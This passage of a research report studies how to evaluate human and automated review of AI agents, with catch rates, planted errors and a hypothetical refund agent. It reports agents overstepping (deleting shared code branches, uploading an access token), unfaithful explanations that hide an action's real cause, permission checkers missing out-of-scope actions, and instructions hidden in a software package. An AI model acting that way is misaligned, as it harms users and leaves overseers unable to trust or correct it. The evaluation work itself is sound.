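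Kim and colleagues' experiment comes close to measuring how the request rate varies with the soundness of the output, though it used a chatbot rather than an agent. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, along with answers from a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. After each answer, participants could write a follow-up question or say they were satisfied.

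| What came with the answer | Asked a question when the AI was right | Asked a question when the AI was wrong | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71% | 65% | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 28% | 28% | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 34% | 47% | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 13% | 26% | 80% | 77% |

People asked more questions about wrong answers than about right ones only when the answers came with sources, perhaps because some had found a conflict between the answer and the links. A question therefore seems to indicate a fault only when people have something to check the answer against.

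An explanation cut the share of people with a question from about 70% to 28%, almost equally for right and wrong answers. If a new version of the refund agent gave explanations by default, the clerks would probably ask fewer questions, and evaluators could easily misread the drop as growing trust or a better agent.

People clicked on a source for about a quarter of the answers that had sources, whether the AI was right or wrong, so a click didn't indicate a fault either. Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Clicking probably helped, since the sources tended to be accurate, but the people who clicked may also have been more careful.

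Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, which may be why people given no explanation or sources agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Participants never received replies to the questions they asked, so the experiment can't show how a reply would have affected their decisions.

### What explanations do to decisions

Most research on explanations doesn't involve requests. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (2022), a review of earlier studies, found that systems usually show the explanation automatically with the decision. These studies are still useful for estimating what a clerk is likely to do after reading an explanation.

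The law school experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed comes from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering the law school questions. On the reviews, as on the law questions, the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words behind the recommendation, and for law questions it was a short argument written by a person.

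Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the reviews either. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence score and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. Explaining the AI's top answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out. The law questions showed the same pattern. On book reviews, however, people who saw the explanation were about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people became wary because these mistakes were obvious.

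Spillner and colleagues' results are slightly more encouraging. When the AI disagreed with someone's first answer, the person switched 48% of the time if the AI was right and 34% if it was wrong. But among people with no experience of AI who read text explanations, the figures were 76.7% and 73.3%, so the text persuaded them almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations fail when checking them is as much work as doing the task. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Most of the experiments involved finding the right exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, it also highlighted its route, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

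In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, it reduced over-reliance, because following a line is much easier than searching for a route. When the AI gave the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people relied on it about as much as when it gave no explanation. In an exploratory test with 15 participants, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and no one accepted a wrong exit. Raising the reward for each correct maze from one cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

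I would expect this to be the more useful result for designing a refund agent.

Checking an explanation such as "the policy covers this refund" takes as long as reviewing the case itself, whereas checking a photograph of the broken parcel beside the relevant clause takes a few seconds. But the maze explanations contained a visible error whenever the answer was wrong, which may not be true of an agent's explanations.

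Studies with clinicians also give mixed results. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight professionals marked brief disturbances in sleep recordings. When they used the AI as a final check, their median performance was about 30% better with explanations than without. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024), 28 clinicians received progressively more information about an AI's breast cancer diagnoses. More explanation did not always improve their trust or accuracy, but they all saw the levels of explanation in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

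### When the agent's account is false

Suppose the agent proposes the $180 refund mainly because the customer wrote an angry email, but tells the clerk that the policy covers broken goods. The policy does cover them, so the clerk can check the stated reason and rightly approve the refund. But the clerk doesn't learn that the angry email influenced the agent, and may trust it later when a customer is angry and the policy doesn't apply.

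An explanation can justify an action without describing what caused it. A language model generates its explanation as text, like its other output, and nothing guarantees that this text matches the process behind the action. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it does. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) applies this idea to the step-by-step reasoning that models write before answering. A model's internal process is hard to read, so researchers look for inconsistencies in its behaviour. For example, a model may give the same answer to two contradictory questions with different reasoning each time, or change its answer because of a hint in the prompt and then give other reasons for the new answer.

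*Lie to Me* (2026) describes tests on Claude models in which researchers cut the written reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it. If a model gives the same answer after a serious mistake is inserted, the written reasoning probably didn't produce that answer.

Models trained to reason at length before answering do better on such tests. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* finds them generally more faithful, but not entirely so. *Lie to Me* cites a comparison in which three of these models were much more faithful than models without such training, but the comparison used only one kind of hint, which tested whether the model was trying to please the user. It also cites evidence that a model's internal draft may be more faithful than the answer it displays, and a clerk would normally see only the answer. A model can also appear faithful while leaving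 out an important factor, as the refund agent does when it omits the angry email.

None of these tests involved an agent explaining an action to its supervisor, so their results don't show how often a clerk would receive a false account. They do suggest that an account could be false, so an evaluator can't tell from a clerk's acceptance whether the clerk was right to trust it. A clerk who opens the reasons, reads them for 50 seconds and accepts will look diligent in the log even if the account was false. Asking more questions may not help either. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and then tried again using follow-up prompts. They gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

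One partial remedy is to base the explanation on a record of what the agent did. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) describes a method that turns the record into a structured, step-by-step report and then writes a short account from that report. Human and AI judges rated these accounts more faithful and complete than those from a language model simply asked to explain the record. But an account can be true to the record and still miss the cause. The record would show that the agent read the angry email, but not whether the email affected what it did. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for identifying which earlier events and sentences drove an agent's action, whether or not the action was a mistake. The shop could use such a method to check a sample of the explanations its clerks had accepted.

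### People who could question an agent

There is little direct evidence about why people question agents or how the answers affect their decisions. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) built an agent that pauses after each important step, explains it and lets the user ask questions or change course. Sixteen people did one task with this agent and another with an ordinary one. Ten used the explanation feature, a median of once per session, while 15 used the feature for exploring a different course, a median of three times.

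Participants gave richer accounts of what the agent had done and said they trusted it more, but they completed only slightly more of the task requirements (53% compared with 50%). One participant said this trust made them feel less need to check thoroughly. Sabouri and colleagues don't report whether people sought explanations more often for faulty steps, or whether the explanations led to correct changes.

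In an earlier study by the same team, all eight participants wanted help in deciding what to scrutinise, so the final version suggested questions. The suggestions probably help users, but the number of questions people ask then partly reflects how good the suggestions are. Other studies exclude people who don't ask for explanations. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) kept only participants who had used its explanation interface at least once, so its data from 131 participants can't show how often people choose not to use it.

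A study to fill this gap would give clerks an agent with known faults and let them ask for its reasons whenever they liked. It would record a provisional decision before each explanation and run long enough to see whether requests became less frequent. For some requests, chosen at random, clerks would get an explanation checked against the agent's records, and for others a plausible but false one. Researchers would correct any resulting mistakes before money moved. Distinguishing a request rate of 30% on faulty proposals from 20% on sound ones would take roughly 300 proposals of each kind, and more if a few clerks supplied most of the data. If clerks accepted faulty refunds more often after reading false explanations than after reading checked ones, the shop would know that some of the approvals that looked most careful, because the clerk had asked for an explanation, were the least reliable.

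## How can an evaluation tell whether an approval was deserved?

The shop could calculate catch rates of 10% for clerk A and 25% for clerk B only because it knew which 20 of the 200 proposals were faulty. A log of clicks doesn't contain that information, so the evaluator has to get it elsewhere. There are four main sources.

| Source of truth | How it can mislead | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, which the evaluator inserts on purpose | They may be easier to spot than real faults, and people who know about the tests may become more careful | Work to design realistic faults, reviewers' time and some goodwill |
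| Expert review of a random sample | Experts make mistakes and differ in strictness | A lot per case, and rare faults need huge samples |
| Later outcomes, such as reversals and incidents | They include only the faults that somebody noticed | Little money, but weeks or months of waiting |
| A second automated reviewer | It may lack the same information as the first reviewer, or have the same blind spots as the agent | Little per case, but someone has to test the reviewer too |

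### Why overrides are a bad sample

An evaluator who checks only the overridden cases, perhaps to save money, will miss the faulty proposals that reviewers approved. Suppose an expert looks at the six proposals that A overrode and finds two of them faulty. The shop learns that A's objections are usually wrong, but not that A accepted 18 faulty refunds. It might even conclude that the agent made two mistakes in 200 proposals instead of 20. B's overrides would look excellent, with five out of six correct, although B accepted 15 faulty refunds.

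The expert should also check a random sample of the proposals A accepted. Suppose four of 40 turn out to be faulty. That suggests about 19 faults among the 194 that A accepted, so A caught roughly two out of 21, or 9%, which is close to the true figure. The estimate is rough, because four in 40 is compatible with anywhere from about eight to about 45 missed faults, or a catch rate between 4% and 20%. The shop can sample large refunds more heavily if it weights the results to correct for each case's chance of selection.

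Random sampling works for the refund agent because a tenth of its proposals are faulty. If only one command in a thousand is dangerous, an expert would have to read about a thousand to find one.

A comparison Anthropic published in August 2026 has a similar selection problem. An AI model graded Claude Code sessions from May and June that the company's safety pipeline had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those where an automated check reviewed the actions. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either arrangement leads to harm. The comparison would hold for all sessions only if the pipeline flagged both kinds equally readily and people used both for similar work.

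### Experts, outcomes and automated reviewers

Experts should judge each proposal without seeing the clerk's decision, since they may otherwise defer to it. Peh and colleagues point out that raters differ in severity and that a rater's severity can drift over time. To check for both, the shop could have two experts judge some of the same cases, and mix a few old cases in with the new ones months later. Even careful experts know only what is in the file, so if a customer lied about a broken parcel, the refund will look sound to everyone.

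Later outcomes can reveal such a lie, but they don't catch all errors equally. A customer who receives $40 too little will probably complain, while one who receives $40 too much probably won't. Reversals would therefore overstate how often the agent underpays relative to how often it overpays. Rejected proposals also have no outcome unless the customer objects, so outcomes are a poor guide to needless overrides.

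Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents took more initiative than the user intended. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code project. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Evaluators can use a log like this as a good source of realistic faults to plant, but they can't use it to estimate how common those faults are.

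An automated checker can judge every action, and several coding agents already use one to decide what may run without asking the user. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these checkers on operations tasks such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up files. A benchmark specified which objects the agent was allowed to change in each task, so the labels didn't depend on the checkers' verdicts.

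| Agent | Out-of-scope actions its checker approved | Authorised actions its checker blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The labels are partly responsible for how bad these results look. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose files. The benchmark allowed it to delete only the user's own, and the checker approved deleting somebody else's. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests and resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code's checker approved 8% of the out-of-scope ones and the other two checkers approved between 20% and 26%. All three also blocked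 far fewer authorised actions.

Human reviewers can also lack the information they need to judge an action. If a shop never told its clerks that refunds on sale items need a manager, an expert who knows the rule will mark the clerks' approvals of those refunds as misses. The refunds may well be faulty, but the clerks missed them because their instructions were incomplete, and a low catch rate would wrongly suggest that they had stopped reading what they approved. Evaluators should record separately whether the action was sound and whether the reviewer had the information to judge it.

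Automated verdicts also vary. Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. When a stronger model replaced the checker's original one, misses fell from ten to one because the new model refused to answer whenever the checker prompted it to reason about an action, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. An evaluator who looked only at the catch rate would have recorded a great improvement and missed the rise in needless blocks, from 23 to 134 among 224 authorised actions in another set of tasks.

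Peh and colleagues cite evidence that models favour their own text, so if the second reviewer is a language model, it should come from a different model family from the agent's. The shop can also treat the reviewing model as one more rater and compare its verdicts with the experts' on a random sample.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

In the same August article, Anthropic reports an experiment with planted errors in Claude Code's permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

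The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Claude Code's automated check stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check stopped 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped six that the check allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands (143 − 6), and neither stopped the remaining 110.

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
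|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Chance can't explain a gap this large. The plausible ranges are about 12% to 16% for the testers' catch rate and about 87% to 91% for the check's.

The testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check allowed (top row). If they had been equally good at spotting all dangerous commands, they would have stopped about 16 of these. Perhaps the commands that the check missed also looked less alarming to people. Using a person as a backup, so that a command needed approval from both the person and the check, would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might do better if they saw only the few cases that the check found doubtful, but the experiment didn't test this.

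The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people at different points. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing was random. If it wasn't, the drop may reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue, since those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

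Anthropic commissioned the study, so its interest in promoting the automated check is relevant here too. The testers were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a database had been wiped, so developers protecting their own code might well be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which would usually make people more careful than they are at work.

The most important missing figure is how often the same testers rejected harmless prompts, because their sensitivity (d′) can't be calculated without it. The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous prompts. That would show some ability to tell dangerous prompts from harmless ones if they rejected only 1% of the harmless ones, but no ability if they rejected 13.6% of those too. Real users reject 3% of prompts, but they are different people doing different work, so their rate can't be substituted for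 the testers' rate.

The article also doesn't report how often the check needlessly blocked the testers' ordinary commands. In March 2026, Anthropic had put that rate at 0.4% of real tool calls, far below the 37% that Yang and colleagues found on tasks with unclear permissions.

The check's performance depends heavily on the kind of fault. The experiment used clearly dangerous commands. In Anthropic's March figures, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, though with so few examples the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), the first independent test, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate, partly because the check didn't monitor file edits.

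Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, accepted the main finding, writing that "confirmation fatigue is real" and agreeing that the automated check was better than constantly asking people. But he noted that the check would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim to have defeated attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads. His example was a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files before running a test. The download command would look routine, so a catch rate for clearly dangerous commands is weak evidence of whether a person or a check would stop it.

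### What airports learned from planting errors

Airports have planted errors in real work for more than twenty years. The X-ray software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener raises the alarm. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The images appeared on 2.9% of bags.

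The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real weapons and other banned items past the screeners. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had about 48% higher odds of catching the item in a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, less than their average on the projected images. Scores on planted errors can therefore help to compare people or track changes over time, but a clerk who catches 90% of planted errors will probably catch a smaller share of real ones.

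Planted errors can also be too easy to catch. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, followed 333 screeners for seven months with a standard set of images, which nearly everyone found nearly every time. The differences between screeners were mostly noise, and their scores on odd and even days correlated at only 0.33. With a harder set of images and a different group of screeners, the correlation reached 0.70 within a month.

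Both papers call for better data on false alarms. When a screener raises the alarm at a bag with no projected image, the bag may still contain something forbidden, such as a large bottle of water, so the software can't determine whether the alarm was needless. Among Hofer and Schwaninger's 333 screeners, the rate of these alarms ranged from 0% to 19%, and some of the screeners with high scores may just have been quick to object. Peh and colleagues write that a test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion". The shop can identify needless objections by also planting sound proposals that look odd, such as an unusually large refund that the policy allows.

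### Rare faults and how often to plant them

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In a classic 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched simulated baggage for tools, such as hammers and wrenches, among other everyday objects. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the share of targets missed was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did.

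Professionals show the same effect. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study that added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read all 100 scans in one session, they missed 12%.

When targets are rare, the main effect seems to be that people become more willing to answer "nothing there". *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People needed much more evidence before reporting a rare target, but their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't change reliably. The shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies, so the average may be too high. The studies tested visual search, not reviews of an agent's proposals, but a similar shift could explain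 why testers stopped fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

Planting errors creates a problem for the evaluator because it makes faults less rare, which can change how often people catch them. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people search for two rare targets, the letters T and O, and then added extra trials with a known target, 80% of them with one letter and 20% with the other. In the real trials, people's success rate at finding the frequently planted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Their success rate for the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been chance.

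If the shop planted only inflated amounts, its clerks might get better at spotting those but not at spotting refunds to the wrong customer. The catch rate for planted errors would then overstate how often clerks catch other kinds. The shop should plant the kinds of errors that experts have identified or that appear in incident logs, in roughly realistic proportions, and report the catch rate for each kind.

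How often to plant errors depends on how common real faults are. A tenth of the refund agent's proposals are faulty, so planting errors in another 2% barely changes what the clerks see. If one in 1,000 of a coding agent's commands is dangerous, planting one in every 20 makes dangerous commands about 50 times as common, and the test measures how people behave under conditions they don't face at work. The Claude Code experiment avoided this by planting a single command per person, but it needed over a thousand people.

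An evaluation can instead plant errors rarely and collect results over a longer period. Suppose ten clerks each review 60 proposals a day, and 2% of the proposals are planted errors. The team will see 100 planted errors in a little over eight working days, but a single clerk will need about four months to see that many. The evaluation can therefore measure the team fairly quickly, but not each clerk.

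### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose the clerks catch 3 of 20 planted errors, or 15%. The simplest formula for the margin of error gives a range from just below zero to 31%, and a negative catch rate is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For a catch rate p in n trials, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.15 and n = 20, the middle of the interval is 20.6% and the margin is 15.4 percentage points, so the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 36%. At 5% the clerks are close to rubber-stamping, while at 36% they stop more than a third of the faults.

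| Caught | Catch rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | 15% | 5% to 36% |
| 15 of 100 | 15% | 9% to 23% |
| 60 of 400 | 15% | 12% to 19% |

Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many planted errors. Comparing catch rates before and after a redesign takes even more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 25%, the shop would need about 250 planted errors before the change and 250 after it. It would need more if a few clerks supplied most of the results.

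A perfect score can also mislead, because a reviewer who catches all of 20 planted errors could still have a true miss rate as high as 14%. By the formula Peh and colleagues use, a reviewer has to catch 29 in a row to show a miss rate below 10%, and 59 to show one below 5%.

In the airport data, Buser and colleagues found that around 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, and reaching that took between 159 and 324 images per screener in six months. In the last half-year, when the images had become easy for most screeners, 82% hadn't seen enough of them. Yet airports in the European Union must retrain screeners who score below a threshold, and some also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

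### Running the test fairly and safely

Planted errors involve deceiving people at work, so the shop should tell its clerks beforehand that some proposals will be tests, what it will do with the results and who will see them. It doesn't have to say which proposals are tests. The airport screeners knew about the projected images, and the radiologists knew about the inserted scans. WBUR (2011), a Boston radio station, reported that the radiologists learned immediately when they had flagged a test scan, so they didn't waste time trying to reach a nonexistent patient's doctor.

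Knowing about the tests can make people more vigilant, and some organisations want that effect. The US Transportation Security Administration's *Threat Image Projection* describes the images as a way to keep officers "focused and attentive" as well as to evaluate them. But a shop that tests its clerks for a month and then stops shouldn't assume that the catch rate will stay the same.

A planted error should be harmless even if the clerk accepts it. In the Claude Code experiment, only the text on the screen changed, so approving the dangerous command never ran it. The shop's software could likewise show a false amount but block its payment. Evaluators should create the false proposal with ordinary code rather than ask the agent to write it. When Peh and colleagues told a model to state a falsehood about a test's materials, it refused, and its explanation sometimes revealed the test.

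The software should reveal the test as soon as the clerk answers, before the clerk emails the customer or corrects the amount in the payment system. It should then show the real proposal and ask for a new decision. Otherwise, a customer could lose a refund because the clerk rightly rejected the fake proposal. Airports do the same, and screeners have to re-examine the bag without the projected image.

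Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more likely to answer "nothing there" when they were told after every trial whether they were right, probably because nearly every message confirmed that there had been nothing to find. The shop should therefore give clerks feedback on the planted errors but not tell them they were right after each ordinary acceptance. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who see threats only as test images may assume a bag is safe once the software reports that no test image is present. A clerk could make the same mistake with the real refund that appears after a test, so the shop should sometimes plant a second error straight after the first.

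## How are the signals combined into a score and built into a pipeline?

The shop can now collect questionnaire answers, approvals, overrides, explanation requests and catch rates for each version of its refund agent, but it still has to decide whether a new version should replace the old one. Some of these measurements don't exist until clerks have used the new version, so the shop has to decide in stages.

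### What each stage can supply

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends a seven-stage pipeline that gradually gives the agent more freedom. The developer replays known failures, runs simulations, lets the agent use tools in an isolated environment, and has people and programs attack it. The agent then works on real cases without being able to change anything ("shadow mode"), handles a small share of real traffic, and goes into full use under continuous monitoring.

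The early stages have strict limits. In the replayed cases, the agent must not break any hard rule. In the stress tests, Qi and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that catastrophic events should occur in fewer than 0.1% of high-risk scenarios. A developer would need about 3,000 runs without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the rate is below that limit.

The pipeline gives little weight to people's reactions. It has no user study, and it uses user feedback and the rate of human intervention only as diagnostic figures that can't block a release. A developer could therefore meet every mandatory criterion with an agent whose reviewers had stopped reading what they review. The table below adds a user study and some criteria for human review, but these are suggestions because they have no established thresholds.

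| Stage | Signals from people | What should block or reverse the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests and shadow mode | None about trust, but shadow mode can record what clerks decide without the agent | The agent breaks a hard rule or repeats a past incident |
| User study | Questionnaire scores, catch and false override rates, explanation requests and the decisions that follow them | Missed faults and needless overrides cost more than with the current version |
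| Limited release | Approvals, overrides, interruptions, changes of autonomy setting, responses to planted errors | The catch rate falls clearly, or a serious fault passes review |
| Live monitoring | The same, plus later reversals and short questionnaires repeated over months | The catch rate keeps falling, or reversals keep rising |

Shadow mode is useful for measuring reliance. Clerks decide the refunds themselves without seeing the agent's proposals, so the shop learns how well the clerks and the agent each do on the same cases. Approval logs don't include these unaided decisions.

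The criterion for the user study combines the agent's faults with the clerks' mistakes because a new version can improve one and worsen the other. Suppose 10% of the old version's proposals are faulty and clerks catch 25% of them, so 7.5 faulty refunds get through per 100 proposals. Only 8% of the new version's proposals are faulty, but its reasons are so fluent that clerks catch just 5% of them. About 7.6 faulty refunds then get through per 100 proposals, so the shop does not benefit from the agent's lower fault rate.

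The shop also has to store the circumstances of each decision. Qi and colleagues' minimum log includes the versions of the model, prompt, tools and policy, as well as permission checks, approvals and human takeovers. To measure trust, the shop should add the interface version, the risk of the task and the clerk's experience with the agent. The interface version matters because a more prominent "accept" button could raise the approval rate even if the agent stays the same. Experience matters because long-standing users may interrupt more often than beginners, as Anthropic found with Claude Code.

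Leaving out the risk of the task can even reverse a comparison:

| | Small refunds accepted | Large refunds accepted | All refunds accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 882 of 900 (98%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 96.2% |
| New version | 495 of 500 (99%) | 410 of 500 (82%) | 90.5% |

Clerks accept a larger share of the new version's proposals for both small and large refunds. The overall acceptance rate falls only because the shop gave the new version more large refunds.

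### What an average hides

The simplest way to combine signals is to put them on a common scale and average them. Raza, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *TRiSM for Agentic AI*, review trust, risk and security management for systems of several agents, and give this formula:

composite score = w₁ × trustworthiness + w₂ × explainability + w₃ × user-centred performance + w₄ × coordination

The weights depend on the application, so a hospital might give more weight to trustworthiness and explainability. User-centred performance can include satisfaction surveys and the number of clarifying questions the agent asks, with fewer questions earning a better score. A refund agent would then lose points for asking a clerk about a doubtful order number, even if the clerk welcomed the question.

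The review also defines a trustworthiness score:

T = (C + R + I) ÷ S

C is credibility (how accurate the agent's output is), R is reliability (how consistent it is over time), and I is how well the agent aligns with the user. S is self-orientation (how much the agent puts its own aims ahead of the user's). T is a rating of the agent and doesn't measure anyone's trust in it.

Dividing by S gives self-orientation a very large influence. If an agent scores 8, 8 and 6 out of 10 for C, R and I, and 2 for S, then T is 11. Raising credibility to 10 increases T only to 12, while halving self-orientation doubles it to 22. This is a serious weakness because Raza and colleagues give no method for measuring self-orientation.

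Averages can also give the same score to very different situations. Suppose the shop gives equal weight to survey trust, acceptance and catch rate, and compares two teams of clerks:

| | Survey trust | Acceptance | Catch rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning team | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Evening team | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

The morning team likes the agent, accepts nearly everything and catches only one fault in ten, while the warier evening team catches almost half. Acceptance rate is a bad measure to include in the average because a higher rate isn't always better. A clerk who starts to catch more faults scores higher on catch rate but lower on acceptance.

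If 20 of 200 proposals are faulty, however, the evening team also rejects about 31 sound ones, compared with four for the morning team. At the costs used earlier ($50 for a missed fault and $10 for a needless override), the evening team's mistakes cost about $836 and the morning team's cost $940. If a needless override cost more than about $14, the morning team's mistakes would cost less. The average doesn't show which team's mistakes cost less, because its weights aren't based on those costs. Giving the catch rate half the total weight would put the evening team ahead by 0.59 to 0.49, but that choice would be just as arbitrary.

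A single score is still useful. Ranking ten versions on six measures requires deciding how much each measure matters, and a formula makes that decision visible and applies it consistently. A manager who sees only the six separate figures may emphasise whichever one favours the version they already prefer.

The main reason to report each measure separately, as a profile, is that the developer needs to know what to fix. Raza and colleagues warn that a single number can mask specific weaknesses, and recommend publishing the breakdown with it. A release decision doesn't require an average either. Qi and colleagues first set limits on harmful outcomes, then look for the best success rate, speed and cost within those limits. If the shop required a catch rate of at least 0.30, the morning team's result would block the release however much the clerks liked the agent. If the shop needs a ranking,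 the expected cost of mistakes is a better basis than an average of rates, because people can check and dispute a weight expressed in dollars.

### Updating trust after each success or failure

In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) model how trust changes each time a machine succeeds or fails. (This is a different Guo from the one who separated reliance loss from discrimination loss.) They use the Beta distribution, which can describe uncertainty about any quantity between 0 and 1. Its two parameters are α, for accumulated good experiences, and β, for bad ones. Predicted trust is the distribution's mean, α ÷ (α + β). Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds a separate fixed weight to β.

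Failures usually affect trust more than successes do. In one illustration, Guo and Yang use a weight of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure. Suppose a clerk starts with α at 80 and β at 20:

| What has happened | α | β | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80 | 20 | 0.80 |
| One success | 100 | 20 | 0.83 |
| One failure | 80 | 70 | 0.53 |
| One failure, then ten successes | 280 | 70 | 0.80 |
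| Ten successes | 280 | 20 | 0.93 |
| Ten successes, then one failure | 280 | 70 | 0.80 |

It takes ten successes to make up for one early failure. A failure after a long run of successes lowers trust by 0.13 instead of 0.27. The order of events doesn't affect the final level of trust, which may be unrealistic if people remember a recent failure more vividly than an old one.

Predicted trust eventually settles at a level that depends on the agent's reliability and the two weights. With weights of 20 and 50, it settles at 0.78 for a person who sees every result of an agent that is right 90% of the time. If both weights are 1, the score is a running estimate of the agent's reliability. A "Beta trust score" could therefore refer to either a person's trust in the agent or the agent's reliability.

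Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials and rated their trust after each one. They trained it on 38 people's data and used it to predict the remaining person's ratings, given that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. They had removed people's interventions from the older models' inputs, so the comparison doesn't show whether a log of overrides would improve the predictions.

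The model reduces the need for questionnaires but doesn't remove it. When people gave a rating only every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085. The model also fitted some people badly, including some whose ratings swung widely and four who almost always reported very low trust.

The model assumes that the machine's ability stays constant and that people learn the result of each task immediately, but neither is true for the refund agent. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people relied more on assistants with a good record than on those with a bad one only if they learned the true answer after each conversation. Otherwise, both kinds of assistant were equally persuasive.

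For the refund agent, it would therefore make more sense to count the failures that clerks notice. Clerk A overrode three proposals in 100, so with weights of 20 and 50, A's predicted trust settles at about 0.93. For a clerk who noticed every fault, it would settle at 0.78. If the model is roughly right, clerks who check badly will come to trust the agent more, because they see fewer of its mistakes.

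Clerks may also influence each other's trust. *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta model to teams, where people adjust their trust in the machine after hearing how much a colleague trusts it. If this happens at the shop, ten clerks' trust scores provide less information than ten independent scores would.

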